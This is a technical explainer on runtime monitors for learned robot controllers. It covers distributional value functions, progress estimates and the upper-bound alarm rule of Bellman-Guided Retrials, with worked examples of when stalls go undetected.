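# Distributional value functions and probabilistic upper bounds for runtime monitoring of learned robot controllers

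## Learned robot controllers, value functions and runtime monitors

Runtime monitoring of a learned robot controller means checking, while the robot works, whether the current attempt is likely to succeed. A robot arm trained on human demonstrations can miss the object it is meant to grasp and carry on with the rest of the motion, because its controller may not detect the mistake. One remedy is to run a second neural network that estimates from the camera images how much of the task is done, and to stop the robot when that estimate rises too slowly. *To Err is Robotic* (Du, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) proposed a version called Bellman-Guided Retrials, in which the second network outputs probabilities instead of one number. The robot backs off and tries again only when its recent progress is too slow even by an optimistic estimate.

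### Policies trained by imitation

A policy is the learned controller, a function that takes camera images and the robot's own state, such as the position of its hand and the opening of its gripper, and returns actions. Usually, people steer the robot through the task many times, and a network is then fitted to the recordings. Du and colleagues collected 500 demonstrations with hand-held virtual-reality controllers for a simulated task of lifting a shower caddy, and used roughly 600 for picking up toy kitchen objects with a real arm. This method, called behavioural cloning, trains the network to produce actions similar to the demonstrator's in the same situation. *RA-VLA* (2026) gives the standard objective of minimising the gap between the predicted actions and the expert's actions.

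That objective trains the network to predict what the demonstrator did next, without accounting for whether the task succeeds. The demonstrations mostly show things going right (the recordings of Du and colleagues contained very few recoveries from mistakes). A small error can therefore put the robot in a situation the demonstrations do not cover, where its next action is likely to be even worse.

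Most current manipulation policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, instead of one action at a time. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, credit chunking with reducing the build-up of errors, but it also delays the response to failures. The policy in *To Err is Robotic* predicts 24 actions and executes 16 of them before it takes in a new image. At 20 actions per second, the arm moves for 0.8 seconds without new visual input, and the policy can't respond to a slip at the start of a chunk until the next one.

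A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers take a model pretrained on images and text from the web and fine-tune it on robot data. The term dates from RT-2 (2023). By late 2025, VLAs could work for hours at a time. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) ran one that made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. But Kadam and Parsa report that OpenVLA and $\pi_0$, which both score above 90% on the simulated benchmark LIBERO, fell to 0% when testers moved the objects slightly from their training positions. A newer model, $\pi_{0.5}$, still scored 38% on one set of tasks. A success rate measured with one arrangement of objects is thus a poor guide to performance with another, which is a practical reason to check each attempt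 as it happens.

An episode is one attempt, which runs from a starting position until the robot succeeds or fails by reaching a time limit. Amin and colleagues allowed 200 seconds for folding a T-shirt and 600 for assembling, labelling and stacking a cardboard box, so a perfect fold that took 210 seconds would count as a failure. Du and colleagues set their limits in steps, where one step is one action, and allowed 400 steps for simulated object lifting and 600 for the caddy.

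### The value function

A value function estimates how well things will go from the current state. The formal definition comes from reinforcement learning, where each step earns a reward $r$ and the return is the sum of the rewards from now on. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) gives the textbook form:

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{i}\, r_{t+i} \;\Big|\; s_t = s\right]$$

The value of a state $s$ is the expected return from starting there and following the policy $\pi$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards.

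The meaning of a state's value depends on the reward. Du and colleagues gave every step before success a reward of −1, gave the final successful state 0, and set $\gamma$ to 1, which removes discounting. The return from a state with $n$ steps to go is then $-n$, and the value of a state is minus the expected number of steps left.

Now let $k$ steps pass. They cost $k$ in reward, and whatever remains is the value of the state that the robot has reached:

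$$V(s_{t-k}) = \mathbb{E}[V(s_t)] - k$$

This is the Bellman relation for the steps-left reward, so long as the task does not finish within the $k$ steps. For example, a state with 100 steps left has value −100. After 20 steps, 80 should be left, and −100 = −80 − 20. If instead the object has slipped out of the gripper and the network still estimates that 100 steps remain, the right-hand side becomes −100 − 20 = −120, so the earlier estimate was too optimistic by the 20 wasted steps. If the object also rolled away, so that 130 steps now remain, the discrepancy grows to 50.

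The relation holds only on average across attempts. Suppose that, starting from the same 100-step state, half of all attempts go smoothly and have 70 steps left after 20, while the other half include a fumble and have 90 left. The average is 80, exactly as the relation requires, but no single attempt has 80 steps left. A shortfall in one attempt is therefore evidence of trouble, but not proof.

It also matters whose behaviour the value function describes. Du and colleagues trained theirs on the same demonstrations as the policy and argued that it should approximate the value of both the demonstrator and the imitator. These two values differ in situations where the imitator does worse, which makes the discrepancy useful as a measure of how far the robot has fallen short of what a demonstrator would have achieved from the same point.

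Some value functions predict discounted success rather than the number of steps left. *V-VLAPS* (2026), which uses a value function to guide a search over action chunks in simulation, trains it towards $\gamma^{T-t}$ for a state at step $t$ of an episode that succeeds at step $T$, and towards 0 for any episode that fails or runs out of time. The resulting value combines how likely success is with how soon it will come. The target also rises unevenly over a successful episode. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, going from 100 steps left to 80 raises it by about 0.08, whereas the last 20 steps raise it by about 0.18. Amin and colleagues count the steps left but add a large penalty for episodes that end in failure. They can do this because their training data includes the robot's own failed attempts. A value function trained only on successful demonstrations has no examples of failure, so it can register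 a failure only as a lack of progress.

### Steps left and normalised progress

Tasks differ considerably in length, so the networks usually predict a rescaled quantity. Amin and colleagues divide the remaining steps by the task's maximum episode length, which puts the value between −1 and 0. Du and colleagues' network predicts normalised progress, $t/T$, which is the number of elapsed steps in a demonstration divided by its total length and runs from 0 to 100% in every demonstration.

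The number of steps left and the fraction of a demonstration completed are different quantities. Suppose one demonstration takes 100 steps and another takes 200, and in each the hand is 50 steps from the end, in the same pose over the same cup. If the label is the negative of the steps left, divided by a maximum of 200, both states get −0.25. If the label is $t/T$, the state in the short demonstration gets 50% and the one in the long demonstration gets 75%. Two nearly identical images can therefore have very different $t/T$ labels, because $t/T$ depends on how long the demonstrator took to reach that state.

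The expected pace also depends on whether the monitor tracks steps left or progress. Over $k = 20$ steps, the number of steps left should fall by 20 in any demonstration. Progress should rise by $k/T$, which is 20 percentage points in the short demonstration and 10 in the long one. $T$ is unknown during a new attempt, so a monitor that tracks progress needs to substitute a typical length. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reads progress from a VLA's internal activations with a linear function and uses the mean length of the successful demonstrations. A robot that works carefully but slowly will look late by that standard even if it will finish in time.

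The progress label $t/T$ can be computed from a recording's timestamps, so no person has to judge how far along the task is. However, the label rises at the same rate whatever the demonstrator is doing. Pausing to reconsider a grasp raises it as much as lifting the object for the same length of time.

### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A runtime monitor turns everything observed so far in an episode, written $\tau_t$, into a score $s(\tau_t)$, where a higher score means a greater departure from successful execution. When the score passes a threshold $\delta$, the monitor raises an alarm. The detection time is the first step at which this happens:

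$$T_\delta = \inf\{\,t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\,\}$$

The monitor of Bhardwaj and colleagues scores the gap between the progress a typical demonstration would have made by step $t$ and the progress the network estimates from the robot's current state. The monitor does not trigger when the robot is ahead of the typical demonstration.

A false alarm is an alarm during an episode that would have succeeded. An alarm normally interrupts the robot, so nobody can tell how the episode would have ended. Researchers therefore measure false alarms by running the monitor on episodes that were completed without interruption. The false-alarm rate is the share of successful episodes with at least one alarm before the time limit. A missed failure is a failed episode with no alarm. Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but causes more missed failures and delays detection of the others.

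Detection time is formally defined as an average over only the failures that set off an alarm, so on this measure alone, a monitor that catches a few obvious failures early and misses all the others will look fast. The share of failures caught by each point in the episode is more informative. In simulation, with the false-alarm rate held at 5%, the monitor of Bhardwaj and colleagues had caught none of the failures a quarter of the way through, 19% at the halfway mark, 54% at three quarters and 64% by the end. Late catches are less useful, since at the time limit the failure is plain without any monitor.

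### Failures that a progress monitor can detect

Learned policies can fail in very different ways. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) divides these into erratic failures and failures to progress, and presents a monitor, Sentinel, built around this division. In an erratic failure, successive action chunks contradict one another. For example, the policy may switch between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right, and the arm hits it. In a failure to progress, the chunks are consistent but do not solve the task. The robot stalls, drifts away or puts the object down in the wrong place.

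Sentinel has a separate detector for each kind of failure. For erratic failures, a consistency check compares the overlapping parts of successive chunks and adds up the disagreement over the episode. For failures to progress, a general vision-language model receives the video so far, a description of the task and the time elapsed, and returns a verdict. There is some evidence to support this division. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) reports that, in simulated tests where most failures were failures to progress, the consistency check caught only 44% of them. Adding a vision-language model, GPT-4o for one of the two tasks and Claude for the other, brought this to 93%, with a 7% increase in the false-alarm rate. Such models are slow, and GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer, but Agia considers the delay tolerable because failures to progress unfold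 slowly.

A network that estimates progress can detect the same kind of failure much faster. Du and colleagues often triggered a recovery within a second of a visible slip. The method works best on stalls. Their examples include a closed gripper hovering over a dropped object and an arm that got stuck after pushing a door handle too near its pivot. It detects erratic behaviour only once that behaviour impedes progress, so a robot that jitters but still advances raises no alarm before it collides with something.

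Detecting that an object is in the wrong place is harder than Sentinel's grouping suggests. A person watching the video would recognise the error, and a vision-language model given the instruction might too. But a network trained only on elapsed time in successful demonstrations may treat the scene much like a nearly finished task, and its estimate may keep rising as it would in a successful run.

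Spills raise a similar problem. On a real robot pouring coffee beans, Bhardwaj and colleagues' monitor scored 0.26 on a measure of how well it ranks moments after a failure above normal ones, where 0.5 is chance. They suspect that a few stray beans change too little of the image for the monitor to detect. Oddly, the same method scored 0.84 on this task when trained only on data from other tasks, though with 20 attempts per task neither figure is firm. Agia acknowledges that the two kinds of failure may not cover every case, and a spill during a motion that is otherwise on schedule seems a plausible example of one that fits neither.

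Even a plain stall can be hard to recognise from a network's progress estimates. Suppose demonstrators take ten seconds to complete a task, so each second should add ten percentage points of progress. The network estimated 62% one second ago and estimates 63% now. If each estimate is accurate to within half a point, the true gain is between zero and two points, and the robot has nearly stopped. If each can be off by five points, the true change could be anything from a loss of nine points to a gain of eleven, and the robot may be exactly on pace. A network that outputs only a single number gives no way to tell these cases apart.

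## What a distribution over task progress represents

A network can predict a probability for each of many possible levels of progress, rather than a single number, so its output also indicates how far off the estimate may be. The idea comes from distributional reinforcement learning, which Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) set out in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*. However, a spread-out prediction can have several causes, and training on demonstrations accounts for only some of them.

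### The return distribution

The return usually differs between attempts that start from the same state. Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the random return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. The value function $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[Z_\pi(s)]$ gives only the average return, while the return distribution gives the probability of each possible return.

In the earlier example of a state with 100 steps left on average, half of all attempts finish in 90 steps and the other half, which include a fumble, take 110. The value is −100, but the return distribution assigns 50% probability to each of −90 and −110.

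The average is less informative when the possible outcomes are further apart. In one of the Atari games that Bellemare and colleagues used, firing the laser too early eventually lost the game. For actions that fired the laser, their network assigned a substantial probability to a return of 0, separate from the higher returns of surviving. An ordinary value function would have averaged these returns into a single number.

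Bellemare and colleagues stress that the return distribution describes randomness in what happens, not uncertainty about the environment. In the example above, the split between 90 and 110 steps would remain no matter how many attempts the network was trained on.

### Fixed bins and quantiles

A network needs a finite set of numbers to describe a distribution. C51, the network of Bellemare and colleagues, outputs a probability for each of 51 fixed levels of return. Progress can be divided in the same way, for example into 50 bins of two percentage points each. A final softmax operation turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1.

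Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, did the reverse. They fixed the probabilities and let the network predict the levels. With five outputs, such a network predicts the levels below which 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of outcomes fall. These levels are called quantiles. The loss for the quantile $\tau$, given an outcome $y$ and a prediction $\theta$, is asymmetric:

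$$\rho_\tau(y - \theta) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(y-\theta) & \text{if } y \ge \theta \\ (1-\tau)\,(\theta - y) & \text{if } y < \theta \end{cases}$$

For the 90% quantile, a prediction that is 10 points too low adds 9 to the training loss, and one that is 10 points too high adds 1. Training therefore raises the prediction until only about a tenth of the outcomes exceed it.

Quantiles do not require a range chosen in advance, which helps when returns vary greatly between states. This advantage matters less for progress, which always lies between 0 and 100%.

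### Training with cross-entropy

To train a network with bins, researchers turn each recorded outcome into a label distribution $q$, which in the simplest case puts all the probability on the bin that contains the outcome. They then minimise the cross-entropy between the label and the predicted probabilities $p$. *Start Classifying* (2026), which uses binned value functions to train language models, gives the standard formula:

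$$L = -\sum_i q_i \log p_i$$

The loss is 1.61 if the network gives the correct bin a probability of 0.2, and 0.69 if it gives it 0.5. Training on a single example would push this probability towards 1. But when many demonstrations contain nearly the same image with different labels, the network has to make nearly the same prediction for all of them, and the average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. If 60% of the labels fall in one bin and 40% in another, predicting 60% and 40% gives an average loss of 0.67, while predicting 90% and 10% gives 0.98 because the loss is very high whenever the second bin is correct.

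A robot with a camera only on its wrist has to take the lid off a pot, put a block inside and put the lid back. In every demonstration, the hand holds the lid just above the pot twice, at 30% and 70% of the way through. The lid fills the picture both times, so the image does not show whether the block is in the pot. Cross-entropy training therefore produces a prediction with two peaks, half of the probability near 30% and half near 70%.

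When an image is equally likely to show 30% or 70% progress, a network trained with squared error to output one number does best by predicting 50%. That prediction is always off by 20 points, for an average squared error of 400, whereas always predicting 30% would give 800. But halfway through a demonstration, the hand is carrying the block and the lid is lying on the table, which matches neither of the stages the image could show.

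The mean is also misleading as the robot moves on. Suppose the robot was at the earlier stage and now puts the lid down on the table. The new image fits only one stage, so the distribution is now concentrated around 35%. The robot has advanced, but the mean has fallen from 50% to 35%, as if it had suffered a setback. The full distribution before the move had half of its probability near 30%, so 35% is consistent with normal progress. The standard deviation would not have revealed the two peaks, because it was 20 points, the same as for a flat distribution from about 15% to 85%.

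### Four sources of width

A predicted distribution can be wide because outcomes vary. The same grasp may hold in one attempt and slip in the next. This variation affects the number of steps left, and it also affects progress labels because $t/T$ depends on the total length $T$, which depends on what happens later.

Human intervention also adds variation to returns. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained robots while a person watched and took over when needed. To measure consistency, they had two operators watch 100 videos of robot failures five times each and mark when they would intervene. For both operators, the timing of over half of the interventions differed by more than a third of a second. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The training method subtracts a penalty just before each takeover, so inconsistent timing can give similar situations different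 returns. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose a network that predicts quantiles.

The distribution can also be wide because an image fits several stages of the task, like the lid above the pot. A second camera or a memory of earlier images would resolve this uncertainty, unlike the uncertainty about whether a grasp will slip. Bellemare and colleagues saw the same effect in Pong, where the exact timing of a reward depends on internal registers that the screen does not show. Their network predicted two peaks, one for the reward still being to come and one for it having already arrived. Its input did not include past rewards, so it kept predicting the reward even after the reward had arrived.

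Another part of the width comes from the labels. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of making them. Putting all the probability in one bin loses the exact position within the bin, while splitting it between the two nearest bin centres preserves the position. The best results came from a bell curve over about six bins, whose width the researcher sets by hand. Du and colleagues use 50 bins and give a third of the probability to each of three neighbouring bins because they wanted broader predictions. That choice alone produces a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, even if every image shows the progress perfectly, so this part of the width carries no information about the robot's situation.

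Finally, a prediction should be wide when the robot is in a state unlike those in the training data, but training does not ensure this. Cross-entropy fits the other three kinds of width because they are present in the labels, either as different labels on similar images or as labels that are themselves spread out. If no demonstration contains an overturned pot, an image of one has no label. The softmax still produces probabilities that add up to 1 for that image. These may spread out, but the training objective does not require it, and they may well concentrate on one progress level, such as 80% complete. Dabney and colleagues state that the return distribution is not designed to capture uncertainty in the estimate itself.

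The same problem can arise with familiar but rare images. If an image appears in only one demonstration, at 62% progress, the loss on that example is lowest when the network predicts 62% with as much certainty as the label allows, even though a second demonstration might have reached the same point at 45%. Estimating this kind of uncertainty requires an additional method, such as training several networks from different random initial weights and checking where their predictions disagree.

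The width of the prediction can mislead a runtime monitor. Smoothing and ambiguous images widen the prediction during normal operation. A failure is likely to produce images that no successful demonstration contains, and the prediction for those images may be narrow and wrong.

### Bins as a training device

Many networks predict probabilities over bins only because this trains better than regression, and their users keep just the mean. Farebrother and colleagues replaced squared error with cross-entropy on smoothed labels in a range of tasks. In a simulation where a robot had to lift 17 different kitchen objects, peak performance was 67% higher than with regression. On Atari games, their method also beat C51, even though C51 models the distribution of returns and their method does not. When they kept the softmax over bins but trained the mean with squared error, the gain disappeared, so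 most of the benefit came from the loss function.

Some theory supports this. Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning*, show that a small mean absolute error is a better guarantee of a good policy than a small mean squared error, and that cross-entropy is better aligned with the absolute error. Their experiments used linear models, which are much simpler than a robot's vision network.

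The spread that such a network predicts may be largely unrelated to the spread of outcomes. In the method of Farebrother and colleagues, each label is a bell curve centered on a single number, the next reward plus the network's average estimate of the return after that. Suppose a coin toss two steps from now decides whether the return is 0 or 100. The average estimate for the next state is 50, so the network learns a narrow curve around 50. C51 builds its label from the whole distribution predicted at the next state rather than only the average, so it would learn peaks at 0 and 100.

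A progress network trained on complete recordings avoids this problem because each recording's outcome serves as its label. The network's bins can therefore represent real variation, but having bins doesn't show that anyone has checked their width.

### The value function of $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$

Amin and colleagues trained a value function of this kind for the VLA $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$. It is built on a vision-language model with 670 million parameters, takes in camera images and the written instruction, and outputs probabilities over 201 bins. The labels are the returns of complete episodes, with the reward

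$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful episode} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed episode} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

A state $n$ steps before a success has a return of $-n$, and a state $n$ steps before a failure has a return of $-(n + C_{\text{fail}})$. Returns are then rescaled by the length of the task's longest episode. If that episode lasts 200 seconds, as it might for folding a T-shirt, one bin covers about a second of remaining time.

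The original paper describes the failure penalty $C_{\text{fail}}$ only as large. RLinf's *RECAP*, an open-source reimplementation, uses 300 by default. With that penalty, if 80% of attempts from a state succeed after 100 more steps and 20% fail after 100 more steps, the returns before rescaling are −100 and −400, with a mean of −160. A state from which every attempt succeeds in 160 steps has the same mean, so only the full distribution distinguishes the slow state from the risky one.

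Amin and colleagues use only the mean. They compare it at two moments 50 steps apart and compute what is known as the advantage, here in unscaled steps:

$$A_t = V(o_{t+50}) - 50 - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. The advantage is the Bellman discrepancy over 50 steps with the sign reversed. If the expected number of steps left falls by 80 during those 50 steps, the advantage is +30, and if it falls by only 20, the advantage is −30. During fine-tuning, the threshold is generally set so that about 40% of the steps in the robot's own attempts count as positive. The policy receives the label "positive" or "negative" as extra text while it learns to reproduce the recorded actions. During deployment, the label is always "positive", which steers the policy towards actions that earlier led to better progress than expected.

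The value function shapes the policy during training but does not monitor it afterwards. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Amin and colleagues (2026) state that the deployed policy does not query the value function. They also say that their way of dividing values into bins worked but may not be optimal. The success of $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ is therefore good evidence that a binned value function has a useful mean, but it does not show that the predicted spread is accurate enough to base an alarm on.

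### Attempts that never finish

A distribution over $t/T$ learned from successful demonstrations is, in effect, conditional on the attempt succeeding, and it has no outcome for "never finishes". Every demonstration has a finite length, so all the labels lie between 0 and 100%, and the softmax divides all the probability among those levels. If the block rolls off the table and out of reach, the robot can no longer complete the task, but the network can only estimate how far along a successful demonstration would be if it looked like this.

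Setting $T$ to infinity for failed attempts would not solve the problem, because $t/T$ would then be 0% at every step, the same label as the start of a successful attempt. A separate bin for failure would work in principle, but the network would need recordings of failures to learn when to use it.

Even training on a robot's own attempts does not guarantee that the progress estimate will drop when something goes wrong. *ReAP* (2026) reports that a progress model called RoboMeter still gave relatively high scores to some failed attempts after researchers fine-tuned it on attempts they had collected. The paper suggests that progress estimates may not capture fine visual signs of failure.

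The penalty in $\pi^{*}_{0.6}$ gives failure a very low but finite return. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) instead treats failure as a separate outcome with an infinite time to success. The benchmark measures how long robots take to move objects such as spoons and batteries from one bin to another. An item counts as a failure if it ends up outside the workspace, lies where it fell until the end of the episode, or causes a safety stop. The main result is the curve $F(t) = P(T \le t)$, where $T$ is now the time to success and $F(t)$ is the share of operations completed by time $t$. If eight out of ten items reach the second bin and two fall on the floor and stay there, the curve rises to 0.8 and flattens. The gap between that level and 1 is the rate of hard failures.

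Arkhangelskiy treats timeouts differently from hard failures. A robot that was still working when the time ran out might have succeeded later, so its time to success is known only to be longer than the time observed. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and standard methods can use it without assuming how the attempt would have ended. Amin and colleagues count an attempt that exceeds their time limit as a failure, just like one that went irreparably wrong. This difference matters for a monitor because a slow robot may only need more time.

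An infinite outcome also makes the mean infinite. To compute an average, Arkhangelskiy therefore replaces infinity with a cap of 240 seconds, which plays much the same role as $C_{\text{fail}}$. The choice of cap can change which policy looks better. Suppose one policy takes 30 seconds in eight cases out of ten and fails in the other two, while another always takes 60 seconds. The first policy averages 72 seconds with a cap of 240 seconds and looks worse than the second, but it averages 48 seconds with a cap of 120 and looks better. Its chance of failure is 20% under either cap, and the curve shows this directly.

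PhAIL's curve summarises many attempts by one policy, whereas a runtime monitor needs a prediction for the current attempt. A network could in principle predict such a curve from the current images, assigning some probability to never finishing. It would have to learn from failed attempts as well as successful ones, so it would lose the main convenience of $t/T$, which requires only the demonstrations used to train the policy.

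## How an upper bound on recent progress triggers an alarm

Bellman-Guided Retrials decides whether an attempt is going too slowly by comparing two progress predictions made one second apart. The comparison needs very little arithmetic, but it relies on two statistical assumptions that a robot's camera images can easily violate.

### One check, step by step

The value function of Du and colleagues takes the camera images from a single moment and outputs a probability for each of 50 progress bins that are two points wide. They trained it on softened labels, which split the probability equally among three neighbouring bins.

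Unlike the policy, the value function does not receive the robot's own state. In a lifting task, the height of the hand would predict $t/T$ quite well in the demonstrations, so a network that relied on it could indicate steady progress while an empty gripper rose from the table. Du and colleagues left this input out so that the network would have to measure progress from visual features. This makes the shortcut harder to use but does not rule it out, since a wrist camera also shows how far away the table is.

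At step $t$ of an attempt, the monitor takes the current prediction $p_t$ and the prediction from $k$ steps ago, $p_{t-k}$. The number $k$ is the lookback window. Du and colleagues tuned it lightly and generally found that 20 steps worked, which is one second at their 20 actions per second. The monitor then combines the two predictions into a change distribution, which they call the delta distribution. It gives a probability for each possible value of $D$, the progress now minus the progress $k$ steps ago. The combination is a convolution:

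$$P(D = d) = \sum_{j} p_{t-k}(j)\; p_t(j + d)$$

For example, the probability of a four-point gain is the probability of 60% then and 64% now, plus the probability of 62% then and 66% now, and so on through all the bins.

Finally, the monitor computes the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$ of the change distribution. The upper bound is $U = m + 2s$, and the monitor raises an alarm if $U$ is below the expected pace $e$.

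Suppose the network assigned a third of the probability to each of 60, 62 and 64% one second ago, and now assigns a third to each of 62, 64 and 66%. The change distribution ranges from a loss of two points to a gain of six. Its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 2.3, so the upper bound is 6.6 points. If demonstrators finish the task in ten seconds, the expected pace is 10 points per second and the monitor raises an alarm. If they take twenty seconds, the expected pace is 5 and the robot continues.

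The mean of the change distribution is simply the difference between the two predicted means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The bound is therefore

$$U = \mu_t - \mu_{t-k} + 2\sqrt{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_{t-k}^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each prediction. A programmer could skip the convolution and get the same alarms. The full change distribution would matter only to a rule that used more of its shape.

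After an alarm, the robot recovers, in these tasks by lifting or withdrawing its arm. It then samples new actions from the same policy, steering away from places where earlier attempts went wrong. The published algorithm runs the check after each executed action chunk, which would be every 0.8 seconds.

### Steps in the main text, percentages in the appendix

The main text of the paper states the rule in steps. With a value equal to minus the number of steps left, the robot should recover if

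$$V(s_{t-k}) > V(s_t) - k$$

or, rearranged, if $V(s_t) - V(s_{t-k}) < k$. In words, the number of steps left has fallen by less than the number of steps that have passed.

The network described in the appendix predicts normalised progress, so the expected pace should be $k/T$, or $100k/T$ percentage points. But the appendix gives the expected progress as $k$, and Du and colleagues state neither the conversion nor the value of $T$. Taken literally, with $k = 20$ and changes in percentage points, the rule would require progress of 20 points per second, which is correct only for demonstrations of 100 steps.

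The average length of the demonstrations is the obvious candidate for $T$. Du and colleagues had this number because they used it to time a simpler method that retries at regular intervals. A smaller $T$ raises the expected pace and so produces more alarms.

### Why the bound is optimistic

Because the estimates are noisy, even an attempt that is exactly on pace will show a gain below the expected pace about half the time, so a monitor that compared only the two means would often interrupt good attempts.

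Interruptions have a cost. Withdrawing the arm takes time, and it may undo a good grasp or knock the object over. Du and colleagues write that the robot should not retry unless "we are quite sure that the robot has made a mistake". They therefore give the attempt the benefit of the doubt and use the top end of the plausible range. The rule is equivalent to requiring a shortfall of more than two standard deviations:

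$$\frac{e - m}{s} > 2$$

If the expected pace is 10 points and the standard deviation is 3, an estimated gain of 5 gives an upper bound of 11, which is above the expected pace, so the robot continues. An estimated gain of 3 gives a bound of 9, which is below the expected pace and triggers an alarm. A missed stall can still trigger an alarm at a later check if the robot remains stuck, but a needless retry has already made the robot lose its grasp.

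The standard deviation also adapts to the task. Suppose the demonstrations last 150 steps and the demonstrators usually hold still for 40 of them while they line up a grasp. The images barely change during the pause, but the labels rise by 27 points, so the best the network can do is spread its prediction over that range, with a standard deviation of about 8 points. The change distribution is wider still, and the bound lies about 22 points above the mean, well over the expected pace of 13.3. The monitor therefore raises no alarm when the robot pauses where the demonstrators did, even if the robot never resumes.

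More generally, uncertainty suppresses alarms. If something covered the camera and the network spread its prediction evenly over all 50 bins, each prediction would have a standard deviation of 29 points. The bound would then lie 82 points above the mean, and no realistic pace would exceed it. A lower bound would instead stop the robot whenever the predictions could not confirm progress. That might be better where continuing blindly could hurt someone, but it would make a grasping robot retry far too often.

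*Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) also avoids needless retries, by having the robot wait until stagnation persists. A single step with little progress is not enough evidence, because noise in the progress model or a delicate movement in contact with an object could also explain it. Even after persistent stagnation, the robot attempts recovery only if the recent movement of its arms and grippers indicates a suitable moment to intervene.

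### Looking back to a familiar state

One purpose of the lookback window is to let enough progress build up to measure. In a 150-step demonstration, a single step adds only 0.67 points, less than the width of one bin.

The other concerns the unfamiliar images that failures produce, for which the network's prediction may be poor. When a bottle has just fallen over, the scene one second earlier was probably ordinary. Du and colleagues argue that the earlier prediction is therefore a reliable reference point, and they observed that unfamiliar mistakes caused drastic inconsistencies between the two predictions. If the monitor compared adjacent steps instead, both images would soon come from after the mistake, and neither prediction would be reliable.

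This helps only with the estimate for the older image. If the network correctly assigns 62% progress to the upright bottle and a second later wrongly assigns 75% to the fallen one, the monitor still computes a gain of 13 points. The protection also lasts only 20 steps, after which the older image shows a fallen bottle too. An alarm is still possible then if the estimates stay flat, but if they rise as the arm continues its usual motion, the monitor's best chance of detecting the failure has passed.

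The monitor of Bhardwaj and colleagues measures delay from the start of the attempt rather than over such a window, so delays add up. A robot that starts 30 steps late on a 150-step task stays 20 points behind, even if it works at full speed afterwards. A monitor with a one-second window stops counting that delay within a second of the robot reaching full speed. A robot that works steadily at 80% of the normal speed loses only 2.7 points in any one second, which is easy to miss, but its delay measured from the start exceeds 13 points after 100 steps.

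*Robometer* (2026) instead computes the correlation between progress and time within a sliding window and reports a failure when the correlation falls below a threshold. Correlation measures how consistently progress rises, regardless of how steep the rise is, so it is perfect even when progress increases by the same tiny amount at every step. The test can detect a noisy plateau or a setback, but it does not check whether progress is as fast as expected.

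### The smallest detectable stall

Du and colleagues do not say how small a stall their monitor can detect, but a limit can be calculated from their settings. The figures in this calculation are not measurements.

If the network reproduces its softened labels exactly, each prediction has the same standard deviation as the labels, $\sqrt{(2^2 + 0^2 + 2^2)/3} = 1.63$ points. The change distribution then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 1.63 = 2.31$ points, and a margin of two standard deviations is 4.62 points. If the robot has stopped completely, the mean change is zero, so the upper bound is 4.62 points.

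In a task with 150-step demonstrations, the expected pace over 20 steps is 13.3 points, so the monitor detects the stall easily. With 600-step demonstrations, the expected pace is 3.3 points, which is below the bound of 4.62, so the robot can stand still indefinitely without triggering an alarm. The monitor can detect this stall only if the demonstration length $T$ is less than about 433 steps, where $2000/T = 4.62$.

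By the same arithmetic, a robot working at a fraction $f$ of the demonstrators' speed sets off an alarm if $(1 - f)\,e$ exceeds 4.62.

| Length of demonstrations (steps) | Expected pace over 20 steps (points) | Speed below which the alarm sounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20.0 | 77% of normal |
| 150 | 13.3 | 65% of normal |
| 300 | 6.7 | 31% of normal |
| 433 | 4.6 | about 0% |
| 600 | 3.3 | only if progress falls by more than 1.3 points |

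The same rule therefore interrupts a slightly slow robot on tasks with short demonstrations but fails to detect a stopped robot on tasks with long ones.

The tasks in the paper were probably short enough for the monitor to detect a complete stop within its window. When lifting training objects in simulation, the policy without a monitor averaged 171 steps, even with each failure counted as the full 400. But a household task that takes 100 seconds has 2,000 steps at the same control rate. The expected pace is then one point per second, and the monitor would need a window of nearly five seconds to detect a complete stop.

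Lengthening the window does not delay the detection of a sudden stall. The monitor raises an alarm once the robot has fallen more than 4.62 points behind within the window. In a 150-step task, a robot that was on pace and then stops falls that far behind in seven steps, or about a third of a second, whether the window is 20 or 40 steps long. A longer window does have other disadvantages. The first check has to wait until the window is full, and a burst of fast work earlier in the window can mask a stall. Slow but sound attempts also fall further behind within a longer window. At 80% of normal speed, a 150-step task passes with a 20-step window but sets off an alarm with a 40-step one.

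These limits assume an unusually precise network. If ambiguous images raise the standard deviation of each prediction from 1.63 to 3 points, the margin grows to 8.5 points, and the longest task in which the monitor detects a complete stall drops from 433 steps to about 236.

Finer bins reduce the part of the margin that comes from the labels. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses 201 bins spaced half a point apart and splits each label between the two nearest bins. The same calculation would give a margin of at most 0.7 points. However, the paper's estimates were wrong by an average of 1.1 points in one task and 3.3 in the other, so that margin would be too narrow unless the errors at the two moments largely cancelled.

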